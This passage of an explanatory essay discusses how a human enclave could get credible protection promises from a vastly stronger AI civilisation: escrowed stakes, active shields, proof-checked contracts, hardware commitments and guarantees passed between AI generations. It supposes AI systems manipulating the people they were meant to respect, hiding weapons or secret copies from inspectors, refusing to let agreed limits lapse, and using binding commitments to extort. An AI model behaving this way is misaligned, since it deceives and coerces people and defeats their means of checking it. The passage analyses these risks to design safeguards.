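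Alternatively, an AI civilisation that valued human self-government for its own sake would protect an enclave even if nobody could force it to. But developers might get this value slightly wrong in training. A system trained to keep people safe could end up overruling them, and one trained to respect their choices could manipulate those choices. The value would also have to survive any changes the AI systems later made to themselves.

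These remedies fail in different ways, and the enclave's position after a failure matters as much as the chance of one.

| Remedy | What a failure would look like | What the enclave could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Several guarantors | One or more withdraw, or refuse to act in a crisis | Appeal to those that remain |
| Reciprocal limits | Hidden weapons or hidden influence, which the enclave might never find | Stop admitting inspectors, at the risk of provoking an attack |
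| Joint control | Deadlock, or a secret copy of the shared system | Withhold its half of the key |
| A limit that expires | The civilisation refuses to let it lapse on the agreed date | Protest publicly, and build if nobody stops it |
| Great distance | An attack that arrives soon after the first sign of it | Use whatever warning it has |
| Protective aims | A slow change in how the civilisation understands its duties | Very little, unless it notices early |

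The enclave would usually know if guarantors or an expiry date had failed. A civilisation's aim of protecting the enclave could give more security than either if it lasted, but the residents might have no way of telling whether it had. Combining all three makes sense, since a civilisation that still cared about the enclave would have little reason to object to an expiry date or outside guarantors.

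### What could make a stronger party's promise credible

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar problem between countries. It asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. A promise made now may mean little once the country that made it is so strong that it no longer cares about its reputation. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

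Generous gestures give the enclave little assurance. Suppose a peaceful civilisation gains 10 from being trusted, while an aggressive one gains the same 10 and another 20 by attacking later. Both would give the enclave a gift worth 5, so the gift doesn't show which kind of civilisation is giving it. Now suppose the civilisation puts up a stake worth 25 that it loses only if it attacks. An aggressive civilisation would then lose more by attacking than the 20 it would gain, so it has a reason to keep the peace.

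Patell and Guest discuss placing such a stake in escrow, where a third party holds it. If the stake is due back on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then and attack. They therefore suggest using chips kept in another jurisdiction, which the owner can use remotely as long as it behaves. The holder could destroy the chips if it saw an attack begin. A strong enough owner might try to seize them first, but it would have to strike two targets at once.

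They doubt that any politically acceptable stake could outweigh what a country might gain from dominating the world. An enclave is a much smaller prize. By the earlier figures, its land would receive less than a hundred-trillionth of a mature civilisation's energy, so a stake of one trillionth of that energy would be worth more than a hundred times as much. The civilisation could spare a large enough stake to be convincing, at least if all it wanted was the enclave's resources. A stake wouldn't stop it from attacking out of fear for its survival, but a well-inspected limit would reduce that fear. The difficult part would be finding a holder for the stake that the civilisation couldn't bribe, overpower or replace.

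The enclave might also be allowed defences that cannot be used to attack. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Such a shield would partly answer the worry that anything strong enough to protect an enclave could also threaten its neighbours. But it would have to recognise an attack correctly, and a cleverer opponent might fool its sensors. The civilisation would also want to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction.

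A temporary guarantee can still be useful. Patell and Guest point out that a weaker country might need protection only until it catches up. An enclave under a limit can't expect to catch up, but the danger it poses to a growing civilisation should shrink. Temporary guarantees could protect the enclave during the early years, when the civilisation has the strongest motive to attack.

### Whether AI systems can bind themselves better than states

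A new leader can abandon a government's old promises, but an AI system could in principle stay exactly the same for a thousand years, because its weights can be copied without error. Other parties could also inspect its code, whereas states can't read each other's intentions in this way. Economists and computer scientists have studied a setting called program equilibrium, in which each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. One program might cooperate only if the other does, so neither side gains by promising to cooperate and then cheating.

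*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a practical version for AI agents that act through software tools. The parties write down what each tool can change and what the agent must never do. A computer then allows each requested operation to run only after checking a proof that it respects the contract. Checking these proofs doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning, so even a much weaker party could do it for itself.

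But the proof covers only what the parties have described. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that the description must include every relevant change while the agent is working, including changes from outside. A contract could stop one system from sending machines across the enclave's border while a system outside the contract still sent them. The enclave would therefore need to know about every powerful AI in the civilisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that its methods would probably not work against superintelligent AI, which the enclave would be trying to inspect.

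Hardware could make promises harder to break for a fixed time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that an owner can bind to a set of rules and can't release early. Two parties could, for example, make matching two-year commitments and renew them after one year. If either failed to renew, the other would have a year's warning. That is more notice than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but the commitments would cover only those chips, and a civilisation with its own factories could make others.

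The hardest commitments to preserve are those that each generation of AI must pass on to the next. Patell and Guest consider a system that refuses to help build any successor without the same guarantee. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, and a new generation appears every year, the guarantee has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. With a new generation every month, that chance is well under one in 10,000. If the chance of passing it on is 99.99% per generation, the guarantee has a 99% chance of surviving a century with yearly generations and about an 89% chance with monthly ones. Small errors therefore matter much more in a civilisation that redesigns itself quickly.

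Patell and Guest add that nobody yet knows how to make AI behaviour this reliable, and that a method for making an AI's aims permanent could make bad aims permanent too. A civilisation that had mistakenly locked in a harsh version of the development limit might be unable to relax it, even if most of its members wanted to.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that, in general, the ability that lets an AI make a trustworthy promise also lets it make a trustworthy threat, which can help with extortion. A civilisation could bind itself to cut off an enclave's power unless the enclave gave up some land, and then truthfully say that it was unable to reconsider. Or it might commit itself to destroying any enclave with an undeclared computing site, and do so after a false alarm. An enclave would therefore want AI systems to make promises of protection that are very hard to revoke, while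 remaining able to reconsider any threat of punishment.
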